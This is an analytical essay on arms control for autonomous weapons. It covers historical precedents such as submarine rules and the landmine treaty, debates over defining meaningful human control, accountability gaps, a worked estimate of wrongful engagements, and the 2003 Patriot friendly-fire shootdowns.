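How much this counts against determinism depends on how badly armies wanted the lasers. Human Rights Watch concluded from interviews with people in the American programmes that the weapons had very limited military use. Scharre and Lamberth think that the lasers would have had some value but that dazzlers can achieve a similar effect. The lasers were feasible and heavily funded, and a rival was already selling one, so the case refutes the claim that such weapons always reach the battlefield. It is much weaker evidence about weapons that commanders consider essential.

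### The rules submarines could not keep

Submarines were weapons of that kind. Under the traditional law of naval war, a warship could attack enemy warships without warning, but it had to stop and search a merchant ship. It could sink the merchant ship only in certain circumstances, and only after making the crew safe.

To obey these rules, a submarine has to surface, losing the concealment that protects it. Even a merchant ship can then ram it or sink it with a small gun. It also has no room for the other ship's crew. German captains nevertheless began the First World War by firing warning shots and searching ships. Britain armed its merchant ships and assured the United States that they would never fire first, but instructed their captains to treat any approaching submarine as hostile. In 1915 the Americans proposed that both sides use submarines against merchant ships only to stop and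 search them. Germany agreed, but Britain refused, partly because it thought submarines could not comply. After two years of alternating between attacks and restraint, Germany declared unrestricted submarine warfare in January 1917, and the United States declared war on Germany that April.

Diplomats then wrote the old rules into the London Naval Treaty of 1930 and a protocol of 1936, which Germany also joined. Both required submarines to follow the same law as surface ships. A submarine had to put everyone aboard a merchant ship in a place of safety before sinking it, unless the ship refused to stop or resisted a search. Lifeboats counted as a place of safety only if the weather was good enough and land or another ship was near.

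On the day Britain entered the Second World War, Hitler ordered his submarines to obey the 1936 protocol. But Britain armed its merchant ships again, and even an unarmed ship could now radio a submarine's position. Within weeks Germany allowed attacks without warning on ships that used their radios after being told to stop, and later all sides dropped the limits. The United States had protested most loudly about German submarines a generation earlier, but on 7 December 1941, hours after the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, the US Navy ordered its forces to "execute against Japan unrestricted air and submarine warfare". In 1946 the Nuremberg judges found that Admiral Karl Dönitz had broken the protocol, but they did not count this towards his sentence, partly because American submarines had fought the same way in the Pacific.

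This case supports determinism best of the three, because a weapon's physical limits defeated a rule that governments had repeatedly endorsed. But governments had also chosen that rule instead of a ban. Russia proposed banning submarines in 1899, when most governments had little idea how important they would become, and Britain proposed it again in 1921–22, but France and other countries refused. Scharre and Lamberth think a complete ban might have worked, and that states could also have agreed to attack only warships. The second suggestion seems optimistic, because sinking merchant ships was the most valuable thing submarines could do for countries at war with an island that depended on imported food and fuel. A ban before 1914 would have required those countries to give up much less.

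### A landmine treaty without the great powers

The CCW's original rules on landmines had the same weakness as the submarine rules. They allowed mines but required armies to protect civilians from them, for example by fencing and marking minefields. Many armies ignored this, some deliberately, and mines kept killing civilians long after the wars ended.

In 1992 six organisations launched the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (Rosert and Sauer, 2020) describes how the campaign turned a weapon that soldiers considered ordinary and useful into a humanitarian scandal. Campaigners published casualty figures from field hospitals and photographs of people who had lost limbs, and disputed the military value of mines. Over a thousand organisations eventually joined. But at the CCW conference of 1995, only 14 countries supported a ban. Because every member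 had to agree, the amended rules of 1996 still allowed anti-personnel mines.

Canada then invited governments to negotiate a treaty outside the CCW. Only states that supported a ban had full voting rights, and they could decide by a two-thirds majority. Russia, China and India stayed away, while the United States attended and tried to weaken the text. In December 1997, 122 states signed a treaty banning the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines. Campaigners against autonomous weapons have been more patient with the CCW. World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’* points out that the landmine campaign left after a single failed conference.

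By 2022 the treaty had 164 members, which had destroyed or removed more than 53 million mines from their arsenals. Rosert and Sauer credit it with almost ending the use, production and trade of anti-personnel mines, and note that some countries outside the treaty had largely complied too. But the great powers never joined, and Russia has used such mines in Ukraine. Scharre and Lamberth suspected that many members had given up weapons they did not expect to need. They noted that in 2014 Finland and Ukraine were already talking about leaving.

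On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended withdrawing from the treaty banning anti-personnel mines. They argued that the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly, and that their forces needed more freedom to choose how to defend the alliance's eastern flank. Finland's government announced a similar plan on 1 April, saying that it wanted more ways to prepare for a worsening security environment. A withdrawal takes effect six months after formal notice. The three Baltic states left on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026. A country at war cannot complete a withdrawal until the war ends, so in July 2025 Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty instead, although the text does not provide for suspension.

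Mines had not improved much since 1997. These governments changed their minds because they were more afraid of Russia, which had never accepted the ban. Norway also borders Russia but decided to stay in the treaty. Technology doesn't easily explain why it chose differently, because the same technology was available to all of these countries. The withdrawals also show that governments find it much harder to keep renouncing a weapon once they feel less safe.

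### What makes restraint last

Scharre and Lamberth consider military value the most important condition. States weigh a weapon's usefulness against how horrible it seems, and they rarely give up one that offers a decisive advantage. But they have mostly refrained from using poison gas in battle, even though it is useful because it forces enemy troops to fight in masks, which make it harder to see, breathe and shoot.

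Autonomous weapons are most valuable for missile defence and under jamming, and add little against fixed targets, so armies would give up less under a treaty limited to attacks on fixed targets. Sauer argues in *Stepping back from the brink* that the military value of autonomy is hard to give up while arms control in general is doing badly, but that the strategic and ethical risks outweigh this value. Scharre and Lamberth write that armies may refuse limits because they believe AI will transform war, even if they are wrong.

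The line between what is allowed and what is forbidden also has to be clear. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that both sides in the Second World War could recognise "no gas" as a limit without discussing it, whereas "some gas" would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom. Limits on bombing depended on such questions, and they broke down after German bombers hit central London by mistake and Britain retaliated. In Scharre and Lamberth's cases, complete bans generally last longer than rules that allow a weapon only in some circumstances.

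A ban on autonomous weapons is less simple than a ban on gas because autonomy, as Rosert and Sauer argue, is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon, rather than a category of weapon. Suppose a drone finds a vehicle and sends a picture to its operator, who decides whether to strike. A software change lets the same drone strike as soon as it calculates a 90 per cent probability that the vehicle is a tank. The drone is now an autonomous weapon, with the same wings, camera and warhead. Its crew might switch between the two settings during one flight.

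Still, states have already banned one weapon by its function. The landmine treaty defines an anti-personnel mine as one designed to explode through "the presence, proximity or contact of a person". Anti-vehicle mines remain legal, even when they have devices that kill anyone who tries to move them. Negotiators put the difficult compromises in the definition and kept the prohibition simple. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people could follow the same pattern, but compliance would be harder to check because a drone's target profile is in its code rather than in a physical part that an inspector can examine, such as a mine's fuse.

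### Checking a weapon's software

States that depend on each other's restraint need a way to check whether it continues. In the assurance game described earlier, good verification makes each side more confident that the other will hold back. Scharre and Lamberth consider four ways to verify limits on military AI.

Inspectors could examine the software. But the owner might fear that they would discover its weaknesses, and could install a different version as soon as they left. Continuous monitoring, or building the limits into the hardware, might eventually solve the problem of switched software.

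States could instead restrict something visible. If they feared swarms of small drones that hunt people, they could ban all small armed drones, whether or not a person was steering them. Cold War treaties similarly limited whole classes of missile, because nobody could easily tell which ones carried nuclear warheads. Such broad bans also take away weapons nobody objected to, and the war in Ukraine has made small armed drones far harder to give up than they were when Scharre and Lamberth wrote.

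The other two proposals are to regulate behaviour that rivals can observe, such as how close an uncrewed warship may come to another country's ships, and to control the advanced chips that AI needs. Rules on behaviour would work best at sea and in peacetime, but new software could change the behaviour overnight. Chip controls depend on a few countries continuing to dominate production, and they would not stop weapons that do not need advanced chips, such as a loitering munition that recognises radar signals.

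The laser protocol has no inspectors, so formal verification is not always necessary. States had less reason to cheat, and a sudden increase in soldiers with burned retinas would have been hard to hide. Rosert and Sauer note that autonomous weapons produce no characteristic injury. A surgeon removing metal fragments cannot tell whether a person or a computer chose the target.

This also weakens reciprocity, which Scharre and Lamberth think restrains armies in wartime more than law or international disapproval does. Nazi Germany murdered people with gas on an enormous scale but did not use it against powers that could retaliate with gas. The threat of retaliation works only if a country can tell that its enemy has broken the limit. If an army wrongly suspects that enemy drones are choosing their own targets, it may drop its own limits in response.

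Arms limits also tend to be easier to keep when fewer countries have to comply. In 1922 five naval powers agreed to limit their largest warships, and the limits lasted about 14 years. The United States and the Soviet Union kept complicated nuclear agreements partly because only two governments had to comply. Many countries and armed groups can get the software and parts for a simple autonomous weapon, so a treaty would need far wider support. The landmine treaty shows that a large group of countries can change behaviour without the great powers, but also that a member may leave when it feels threatened by a country outside the treaty.

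### Are lasers a fair precedent?

Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic in 2015, presented the laser protocol as a model for banning fully autonomous weapons. Critics of both weapons feared they would spread to terrorists and repressive governments, and thought many people would find them abhorrent. Governments worried that banning either would hold back useful technology. Laser-guided weapons and laser eye surgery developed despite the laser ban, so a narrow ban on autonomous weapons need not stop work on self-driving vehicles or other civilian robots.

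Human Rights Watch accepted that blinding lasers were a specific type of weapon that would not have transformed warfare, whereas autonomous weapons are a broad class that might. It concluded that this difference made a ban more urgent. Crootof replied that it makes a ban less likely to succeed. She used her own historical research and that of another lawyer, Sean Watts, to list twelve conditions that favour a ban, including that the weapon is ineffective, that armies have alternatives, and that they have not yet adopted it. She found that only one, an active public campaign, clearly favoured a ban on autonomous weapons. She thought these weapons resembled submarines and crossbows more than blinding lasers, but that states might regulate weapons they would not prohibit, as they had with nuclear weapons.

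Crootof has the better argument about feasibility, because governments don't become more willing to give up a weapon just because it is more dangerous. But people can change several of her conditions. In early 1995 American officials still opposed a laser treaty, and campaigners helped change their minds within months. Autonomous weapons that target people might be a closer match to blinding lasers than autonomous weapons in general are, especially if armies can achieve the same results with weapons under closer control.

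Rosert and Sauer recommend requiring human control over the use of force instead of banning a category of machine. This avoids having to list every possible "killer robot". In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, they also warn campaigners against relying on the argument that machines cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, because that argument would make the weapons acceptable once machines could. They prefer to argue that letting a machine decide to kill a person violates human dignity, however accurate the machine is.

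Like the submarine rules, a requirement of human control allows the weapon but regulates how people use it. If the requirement made a sailor approve every shot at an incoming missile, crews would abandon it as quickly as submarine captains abandoned the duty to surface. Requiring a commander to limit the targets, area and duration beforehand would hinder armies much less, but rivals would struggle to check that anyone had done so.

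## The 2013 proposal for meaningful human control and the attempts to define it

Governments that require human control over weapons must decide how much control is enough. In March 2013 a British defence minister, Lord Astor, promised the House of Lords that the operation of weapons would "always be under human control". A month later the campaign group Article 36 compared this promise with a 2011 Ministry of Defence paper. The ministry had described an unmanned aircraft that searches for a type of target and reports to a supervisor, who decides whether to attack. It called letting the aircraft fire based on its own sensors "only a small technical step", and thought this would be legal if the system applied the law of war properly. Such an aircraft would still have been consistent with Lord Astor's promise, because a person would have sent it on its mission.

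Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) argued that a promise of "human control" rules out almost nothing, because a person sets some parameters for even the most autonomous weapon. It therefore called for international law to require "meaningful human control over individual attacks", with three minimum conditions. The operator and planners must have adequate information about the target area, the weapon's effects and why each target was suggested, a person must take a positive action to start the attack, and those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. In a Commons debate that June, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Lethal Autonomous Robotics* (2013), a minister repeated Lord Astor's promise and added that a person always sets the parameters when defensive systems run automatically, which Article 36 had already argued was not enough.

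### Why the phrase included "individual attacks"

A loitering munition like the radar-hunting one described earlier could instead carry an infrared camera and a target profile for armoured vehicles. Its crew could tell it to search 40 square kilometres of farmland for two hours. Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013) discusses a similar weapon, an artillery shell with sensors that detect engine heat, and warns that it could mistake a tractor, a lorry or a school bus for a target.

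In the law of war, the duties of distinction, proportionality and precautions apply to each attack. Richard Moyes, the group's managing partner, explained in a 2016 paper for Article 36 that one attack may include several strikes, for example on a column of tanks, but needs some limit in space and time. If a commander could count everything the munition does in two hours as one attack, a single decision would cover vehicles that nobody had considered. If a hundred munitions flying for a week also counted as one attack, the commander's legal judgement would mean very little.

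Moyes feared that autonomy would gradually stretch the legal meaning of "attack" in this way. He thought the legal reviews states already conduct on new weapons could not prevent this, because the weapons would change the meaning of the test the reviews apply. (The group shares its name with the treaty article that requires those reviews.) He also admitted that the law does not specify how far apart the tanks can be before one attack becomes two.

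Other people soon dropped the reference to attacks. In November 2013 Human Rights Watch asked for meaningful human control over "targeting and kill decisions", and others applied the phrase to weapon systems as a whole. The wording matters because good engineering and an off switch might give an army control over a weapon system, but control over individual attacks requires someone to make a fresh judgement each time.

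### Why an undefined phrase spread

The idea reached the United Nations within weeks. Christof Heyns, the UN's expert on unlawful killings, told the Human Rights Council in 2013 that people should "in one way or another retain meaningful control over weapons of war". IBTimes UK's *UK Stance on Autonomous Killer Robots is 'Meaningless' says Campaign Group* reported that Britain was the only one of 26 countries that thought existing law was sufficient. Delegations from 87 countries attended the first CCW meeting on autonomous weapons in May 2014. Austria, Croatia, Germany, Norway and Switzerland strongly supported human control over individual attacks, according to the Australian Army Research Centre.

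*The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), explains part of the concept's appeal to diplomats. They could discuss human control without technical knowledge or forecasts about artificial intelligence. They also did not need an exact definition, since the law of war already includes undefined terms such as "unnecessary suffering".

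The phrase also let countries avoid arguing about what "autonomous" means. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, describe two conflicting definitions. The British defence ministry reserved the word for machines that understand a commander's broader intentions, which no existing weapon did. The American definition covered any weapon that selects and engages targets by itself, including missile defences that hardly anyone objected to. Countries that disagreed about which weapons were autonomous could still discuss how much control people should have over all of them. Amoroso and Tamburrini credit the phrase with "constructive ambiguity".

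Moyes had deliberately left "meaningful" open to show that states still had to decide what kind of control was necessary. He thought "sufficient", "effective" or "appropriate" would be just as vague. He also disliked "appropriate", the word used in American policy, because it makes the standard depend on the context.

Because the phrase was so open, a government could endorse it and keep every weapon it had. Crootof, the lawyer who doubted that blinding lasers were a useful precedent, described a worse danger in a 2016 article, *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*: a vague new standard could weaken the law that already protects civilians. If a treaty treated any human approval as meaningful control, an army whose operators approved strikes after a two-second glance could claim to have met the one rule written for autonomous weapons, even if it had skipped feasible precautions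 that the older law required. Crootof wanted existing humanitarian law to serve as a floor, so that no interpretation of the phrase could allow what that law forbids. This would prevent the abuse, but it would not settle how much more control states should require. Twelve years after Article 36 coined the phrase, *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025) still called it relatively vague and contested in law.

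### What the crew must know and be able to do

Moyes's 2016 paper replaced the three conditions of 2013 with four elements, all of which affect how much control people have over the munition.

The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent. The crew should be able to predict how the munition will respond to what it encounters. If its camera fails, the munition should disarm itself instead of diving at random. The crew, and not only the engineers, should understand how it identifies a vehicle.

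The crew also needs accurate information about the commander's intended outcome, the weapon, and the place. For instance, they should know that the profile fits some tractors and that farmers are bringing in the harvest. Moyes argued that, in equally complex surroundings, a larger area or a longer search always means less control, because the crew knows less about what the munition will meet. But a large stretch of sea may be easier to understand than a small part of a town.

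Human judgement and action have to be timely. If the crew launches at nine o'clock using pictures taken at eight, families may have driven into the area since then. The longer the munition flies, the more the crew needs a way to stop it. Moyes also required that the commander be held accountable, along with the organisations that build and maintain the weapon and supply the intelligence.

He did not set a minimum standard for any of the four elements, so a government could agree with them all and still insist that two hours over farmland was acceptable.

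### Control before, during and after an attack

Moyes developed the four elements with Heather Roff, a researcher at Arizona State University. In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Roff and Moyes (2016) divide control into layers. Before a war, people design, buy and test the weapon, train its crews and write rules about where they may use it. During an attack, a commander weighs what the weapon will probably do in a particular place against the risks. Afterwards, investigators and courts establish who was responsible. The layers depend on one another. If the engineers didn't design the munition to store its camera images, an investigator may be unable to find out why it targeted a tractor.

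Roff and Moyes insist on control at the tactical level, where people decide on particular attacks, so a general's approval of the whole campaign does not count. But they would accept timely intervention by "another system, process, or human." This is sensible for a circuit that disarms a faulty warhead in microseconds, but such a circuit can respond only to problems its designers foresaw.

The legal scholar Merel Ekelhof objected that participants in this debate often pictured one person controlling one weapon. In *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she described how air forces select targets. Analysts, planners, lawyers and commanders make many of the important decisions before a pilot takes off, and the pilot may release a guided bomb at coordinates without seeing the target. Control is spread over the whole process, so anyone who examines only the last person in it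 will miss most of that control.

This is hard to dispute as a description of modern air war. The Dutch government drew a more permissive conclusion, that commanders could exercise meaningful control while planning an operation, in what it called the "wider loop". Amoroso and Tamburrini answer that this may work for a fixed target that planners have already identified, but not for a weapon that looks for targets after launch. Planners who send a bomb to a set of coordinates have checked a particular building, but those who send the loitering munition can study the district for a week and still know nothing about the tractor that crosses it at twenty to eleven. Spreading control among many people can also lead each of them to assume that somebody else made the important check.

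### How strict can the standard be?

In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre (2015), then at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, began with weapons already in use. A fighter pilot may have only seconds to decide whether to fire at an aircraft too distant to see, and relies entirely on sensors and computers. At least 30 countries had defences that could shoot down incoming missiles or rockets under human supervision, without a person approving each shot. Horowitz and Scharre thought that a definition which ruled out such uncontroversial weapons would fail to win support and would miss what was new about autonomy.

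Under one proposed definition, meaningful human control has three components. First, people make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. Second, they know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their actions are lawful. Third, the weapon is carefully designed and tested, and people are trained to use it, so that they can control it effectively. The definition doesn't require any one person to know everything, provided that each person is accountable for their own part.

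Horowitz and Scharre contrasted this with a stricter standard from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics that supports a ban. In 2014 the committee had demanded that commanders have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and a way to abort an attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre replied that soldiers have lacked such awareness since at least the invention of the catapult, and that nobody can abort an attack with a sling once the stone is released.

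They are right that no commander has full awareness. The point about the sling is weaker. A stone is in the air for a few seconds and cannot switch targets, whereas the loitering munition has two hours in which the situation can change, and it selects its own target at the end. The ability to abort therefore matters much more for the munition. Measuring control against current practice also assumes that current practice is good enough.

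Horowitz and Scharre left open whether meaningful human control adds anything to existing law. Some people see it as a way to ensure that armies can obey the law. Others think using a weapon without it would be wrong even if the weapon complied with every existing rule, because a person should make the moral decision to kill.

### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of when people are responsible for their own actions. On this theory, a person controls an action if the process behind it would respond to strong reasons for acting differently, and if that process is the person's own. Someone acting under a powerful drug does not respond to such reasons. Someone who has been brainwashed may respond to reasons, but those reasons are another person's.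 Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the soldiers, software and weapon together as one such process, and derive two conditions for meaningful human control.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's "tracking" condition requires the whole system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. They test this by asking what would happen if the facts were different, an idea from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. In a wide range of circumstances, a munition should recognise a troop carrier when one is there, and should not report one if a tractor were there instead. They mention software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It scored well by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures. A munition's software could likewise pass its tests by recognising hot engines on cold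 ground, then fail in summer.

"Tracing" requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. The person need not be present when the harm occurs. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car, but is responsible for having chosen to drink before driving.

The same person must have both kinds of understanding, and well-meaning people can easily fail this test. Suppose the munition's programmers know that it confuses tractors with troop carriers but consider its use the army's responsibility. The commander accepts full responsibility but is poorly trained and believes the munition never makes that mistake. Nobody meets the tracing condition. The remedy is better training and communication, which requiring someone to press a button would not provide.

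These conditions would allow a weapon to be under meaningful control without anyone approving each strike. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think this is possible in principle, but not with existing weapons in complicated surroundings. They also accept that a commander who deliberately uses an indiscriminate weapon to break the law has meaningful control over it, and is guilty for that reason. Their account is the clearest about what can go wrong between people and machines, but it would be hard to write into a treaty because governments would still have to agree on whose reasons count and how reliably a weapon must respond to them.

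### Who answers for the school bus?

Suppose the munition destroys a school bus. A soldier who recognised the bus and fired anyway would have committed a war crime, but a court generally has to prove intent or knowledge. The commander expected the munition to find armoured vehicles. The programmers had never tested it on that model of bus, and the manufacturer had sold it for use in open desert. If all of this is true, nobody is criminally responsible. Writers on autonomous weapons call this the accountability gap.

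The philosopher Susanne Burri argues that the responsibility gap closes if commanders use autonomous weapons only where they know the conditions for a permissible attack will hold. In her view, a commander who uses one anywhere else is to blame for the result. Amoroso and Tamburrini object that this requires commanders to predict what the weapon will do, which gets harder as the battlefield gets more crowded. A commander can then plausibly say that nobody could have predicted the result.

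Roff suggested treating advanced autonomous weapons like the marine mammals that navies train to find mines and divers. A handler who trains an animal badly is guilty of neglecting a duty, whatever the animal intended. Applying the same standard to weapons would let armies punish carelessness, although she and Moyes note that international law has no framework for prosecuting recklessness in combat. A state could also pay compensation regardless of fault. Amoroso and Tamburrini support holding individuals responsible as well, because compensation does not condemn anyone for a crime.

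Wars already cause deaths for which nobody is guilty, as when a guided bomb's fin jams. Armies choose how many decisions to give to software, but not how often fins jam. If they give it more without assigning new duties to designers and commanders, their choice will widen this gap in responsibility.

### Five levels of control

Amoroso and Tamburrini expect a person to do three things. As a "fail-safe actor", the person stops a malfunction from turning into an attack on civilians. As an "accountability attractor", they make sure a court could hold someone responsible. As a "moral agency enactor", they ensure that a decision about someone's life comes from a being capable of moral decisions. Amoroso and Tamburrini doubt that one rule could secure all three for every weapon, so they adapt a scale by the computer scientist Noel Sharkey. The table applies the scale to the loitering munition.

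| Level | Who does what | The loitering munition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | The operator finds a troop carrier on the video and sends the munition to it |
| 2 | Software suggests targets and a person chooses | The screen shows five vehicles and the operator picks one |
| 3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve it | The screen shows one vehicle and the munition waits for a yes |
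| 4 | Software selects and attacks, but a person can stop it | The munition announces its dive and the operator has ten seconds to cancel |
| 5 | Software selects and attacks with nobody involved after launch | The munition dives without announcing it |

They would require level 1 or 2 for all weapons unless states agreed on an exception. Level 3 could be acceptable for targets that people had already chosen during planning, or in places without civilians, such as the high seas. They would allow level 4 only for defences against objects such as incoming shells, because giving people only a veto encourages automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Level 5 would be unacceptable unless the area and time were so limited that the operator had, in effect, chosen the target.

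Over farmland, the munition would therefore need a working radio link and an operator who chooses each target. If the enemy jammed the link, the munition would have to abort the attack. Governments that expect heavy jamming will be reluctant to accept this military disadvantage.

At least one air force has asked for more human control than its weapon originally allowed. Britain's Brimstone missile could search for vehicles on its own inside a "kill box" drawn by its operator. This worked, but it broke the rules of engagement for the campaign in Afghanistan, so the Royal Air Force urgently ordered a modified version that let a person pick the target with a laser. The air force was fighting an enemy without tanks, among civilians, and might have chosen differently in a war against massed armour.

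### Counting wrongful strikes

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), written for the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, sets out three kinds of control, and the munition's crew could apply all of them. They could restrict the munition to one type of vehicle and a twenty-minute flight, use it only in areas that civilians have left, and keep a video link and the power to abort.

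A simple sum with invented figures shows why the search area matters so much. Suppose each square kilometre contains, on average, 0.5 civilian vehicles that resemble the target, and the software mistakes 2 per cent of them for it. If the munition examines each vehicle once and can attack everything it matches, a search of 40 square kilometres produces on average

40 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.4 wrongful engagements.

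Limiting the search to 4 square kilometres gives

4 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.04.

A hundred such searches would lead to about forty wrongful engagements over the larger area and four over the smaller one. A munition with a single warhead can hit only one tractor, so it would cause slightly fewer. The chance that it mistakes at least one of the twenty vehicles in the larger area for a target is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 per cent.

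The smaller area is safer partly because the munition searches less ground. If the crew covers the whole district in ten small searches, the expected total is 0.4 again. UNIDIR had raised a similar doubt about time limits, asking whether operators would simply reactivate the weapon whenever its time ran out. Smaller searches help only if someone looks again before each one. If the crew notices that twelve of the twenty vehicles are near a village and leaves that part out, eight vehicles remain and the expected total falls to 0.16. This is a strong practical reason to require control over individual attacks.

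The calculation assumes that vehicles stay where they are. If new vehicles replace all twenty every half hour, a two-hour search covers eighty, and the expected number of wrongful engagements rises from 0.4 to 1.6.

An average of 0.4 mistaken attacks per search also doesn't show whether the mistakes happen together. If the errors are independent, the munition usually makes none or one in a search. But suppose all twenty vehicles are the same model of tractor, and there is a 2 per cent chance that the evening light makes every one of them look like a target. The average is still 0.4, but 98 searches out of a hundred produce no mistakes and the other two lead to attacks on twenty tractors each. Munitions that run the same software could share such an error across an entire front, and an enemy who discovered it could trigger it deliberately.

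The calculation also cannot measure the moral and legal judgement involved. A vehicle may contain one farmer or forty children. The munition may correctly identify a troop carrier whose crew is surrendering, or one parked beside a clinic, and neither case would count as an error in the calculation. A commander still has to decide whether what the attack would achieve justifies a risk of 0.04.

### Do human decision-makers deserve the trust?

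Engineers could also get from 0.4 to 0.04 without reducing the search area, by cutting the error rate from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent. Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, favoured this kind of approach in a 2019 article, *Lethal Autonomous Weapons: Meaningful Human Control or Meaningful Human Certification?* She argued that people make poor decisions under the pressure of combat, and that governments should concentrate on certifying that autonomous weapons perform better than people do.

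Certifiers would have found that the munition misidentified tractors long before an operator with ten seconds to act could have. Horowitz and Scharre's standard also includes thorough testing, and Roff and Moyes would build control into design. But Parnas's objection to the "Star Wars" software also applies to certification, because an enemy will try to create conditions that the tests did not include. Certifiers also cannot judge in advance whether a particular strike will be worth the harm it causes. Certification can therefore make human control more effective but cannot replace the commander's decision.

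A human check could also reduce the figure. An operator who rejects nine out of ten false matches brings 0.4 down to 0.04, while one who rejects only one in ten reduces it only to 0.36. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller doubts that people do this well. In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), he argued that critics compare machines with an imaginary soldier who perceives accurately, reasons calmly and acts accordingly. Psychological research shows that real soldiers are biased, frightened, angry and tired. If machines came to comply with the law better than such soldiers, insisting on human control could lead to more civilian deaths.

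The political theorists Elke Schwarz and Neil Renic replied in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* that Heller trusted the technology too much and human judgement too little. In another 2023 article, *Crimes of Dispassion*, they argued that many of history's worst killings were systematic and detached. Removing anger from killing is therefore not clearly a moral improvement, and it may also remove the hesitation that sometimes stops a soldier from firing.

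Heller is right that nobody should assume human judgement is good merely because it is human. His argument is strongest against people who defend human control only as a way to reduce mistakes, and much weaker against the view that a person should bear the moral responsibility for killing. Even if machines made fewer mistakes on average, people could still catch some of them because, as Amoroso and Tamburrini point out, people and machines fail in different ways. In tests, image-recognition systems have mistaken school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles, errors that almost any person would notice. An operator could spot such errors, but only with time to look and a clear picture of the target. If the screen shows only a coloured box marked "tank", even a careful operator cannot tell whether the label is wrong.

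## Patriot and Aegis: human control that existed mainly on paper

Patriot is an American air defence system that fires missiles from the ground at aircraft and other missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it shot down two friendly jets, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. Soldiers were at the controls both times and could have prevented either attack, but they had little information to check the computer's identification of the targets against.

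### How Patriot classifies an aircraft

Patriot's radar follows each object in the sky as a "track". A computer compares the track's flight path and other features with stored profiles, then shows the operators a symbol for an aircraft or a particular kind of missile. Patriot also uses "identification friend or foe" (IFF), a radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically. An aircraft that doesn't answer may be hostile, or its equipment may be broken.

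In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, traces the automatic mode in *Patriot Wars* (2017) to Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. He points out that Patriot operates much lower, where the sky is crowded and mistakes are more likely, and that the Army at first told units not to use the automatic mode.

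That changed in the Gulf War of 1991, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to direct each step of the defence. The Army was delighted with Patriot, although a congressional inquiry later found that it had destroyed fewer than 9 per cent of the Iraqi Scud missiles. The Army then gave crews less training and staffed them with less experienced soldiers. For twelve years it taught Patriot officers to concentrate on ballistic missiles. Some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft "have atrophied", according to a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

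### The Tornado

Shortly before three in the morning on 23 March 2003, a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado that was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The pilot and navigator died instantly. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the crew was watching for ballistic missiles when the Tornado appeared on their display as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They sent an IFF signal, got no reply, and fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

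The computer's profile of an anti-radiation missile was very broad because its programmers had based it on the many types available worldwide. The inquiry thought they should have based it on the missiles Iraq was known to have. When the Tornado began its descent, its flight path fitted the profile.

The aircraft's IFF had failed, probably because of a power fault that gave no warning in the cockpit. The battery also lacked the codes for a second, simpler form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so its crew reached headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and had no wider picture of who was flying where. The inquiry called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working separately from other units, though people still operated it.

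The crew had about a minute to decide according to the Ministry of Defence, and less than ten seconds according to Hawley (2007) in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*. Even a minute was little use to a crew with no other source of information, but waiting might have helped, because the inquiry found that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had taught its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not taught them to recognise false alarms.

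US Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that the crew had followed its procedures and rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry agreed but counted those rules among the causes of the accident.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted an extra check before Patriot fired again. They left the system in automatic mode but had units keep their launchers on standby, so it could not fire until someone made a launcher ready.

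On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying his F/A-18 back to an aircraft carrier. According to Hawley, interference between radars produced a false track that Patriot classified as a ballistic missile. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for a ballistic missile with its own radar, found White's aircraft instead, and hit it.

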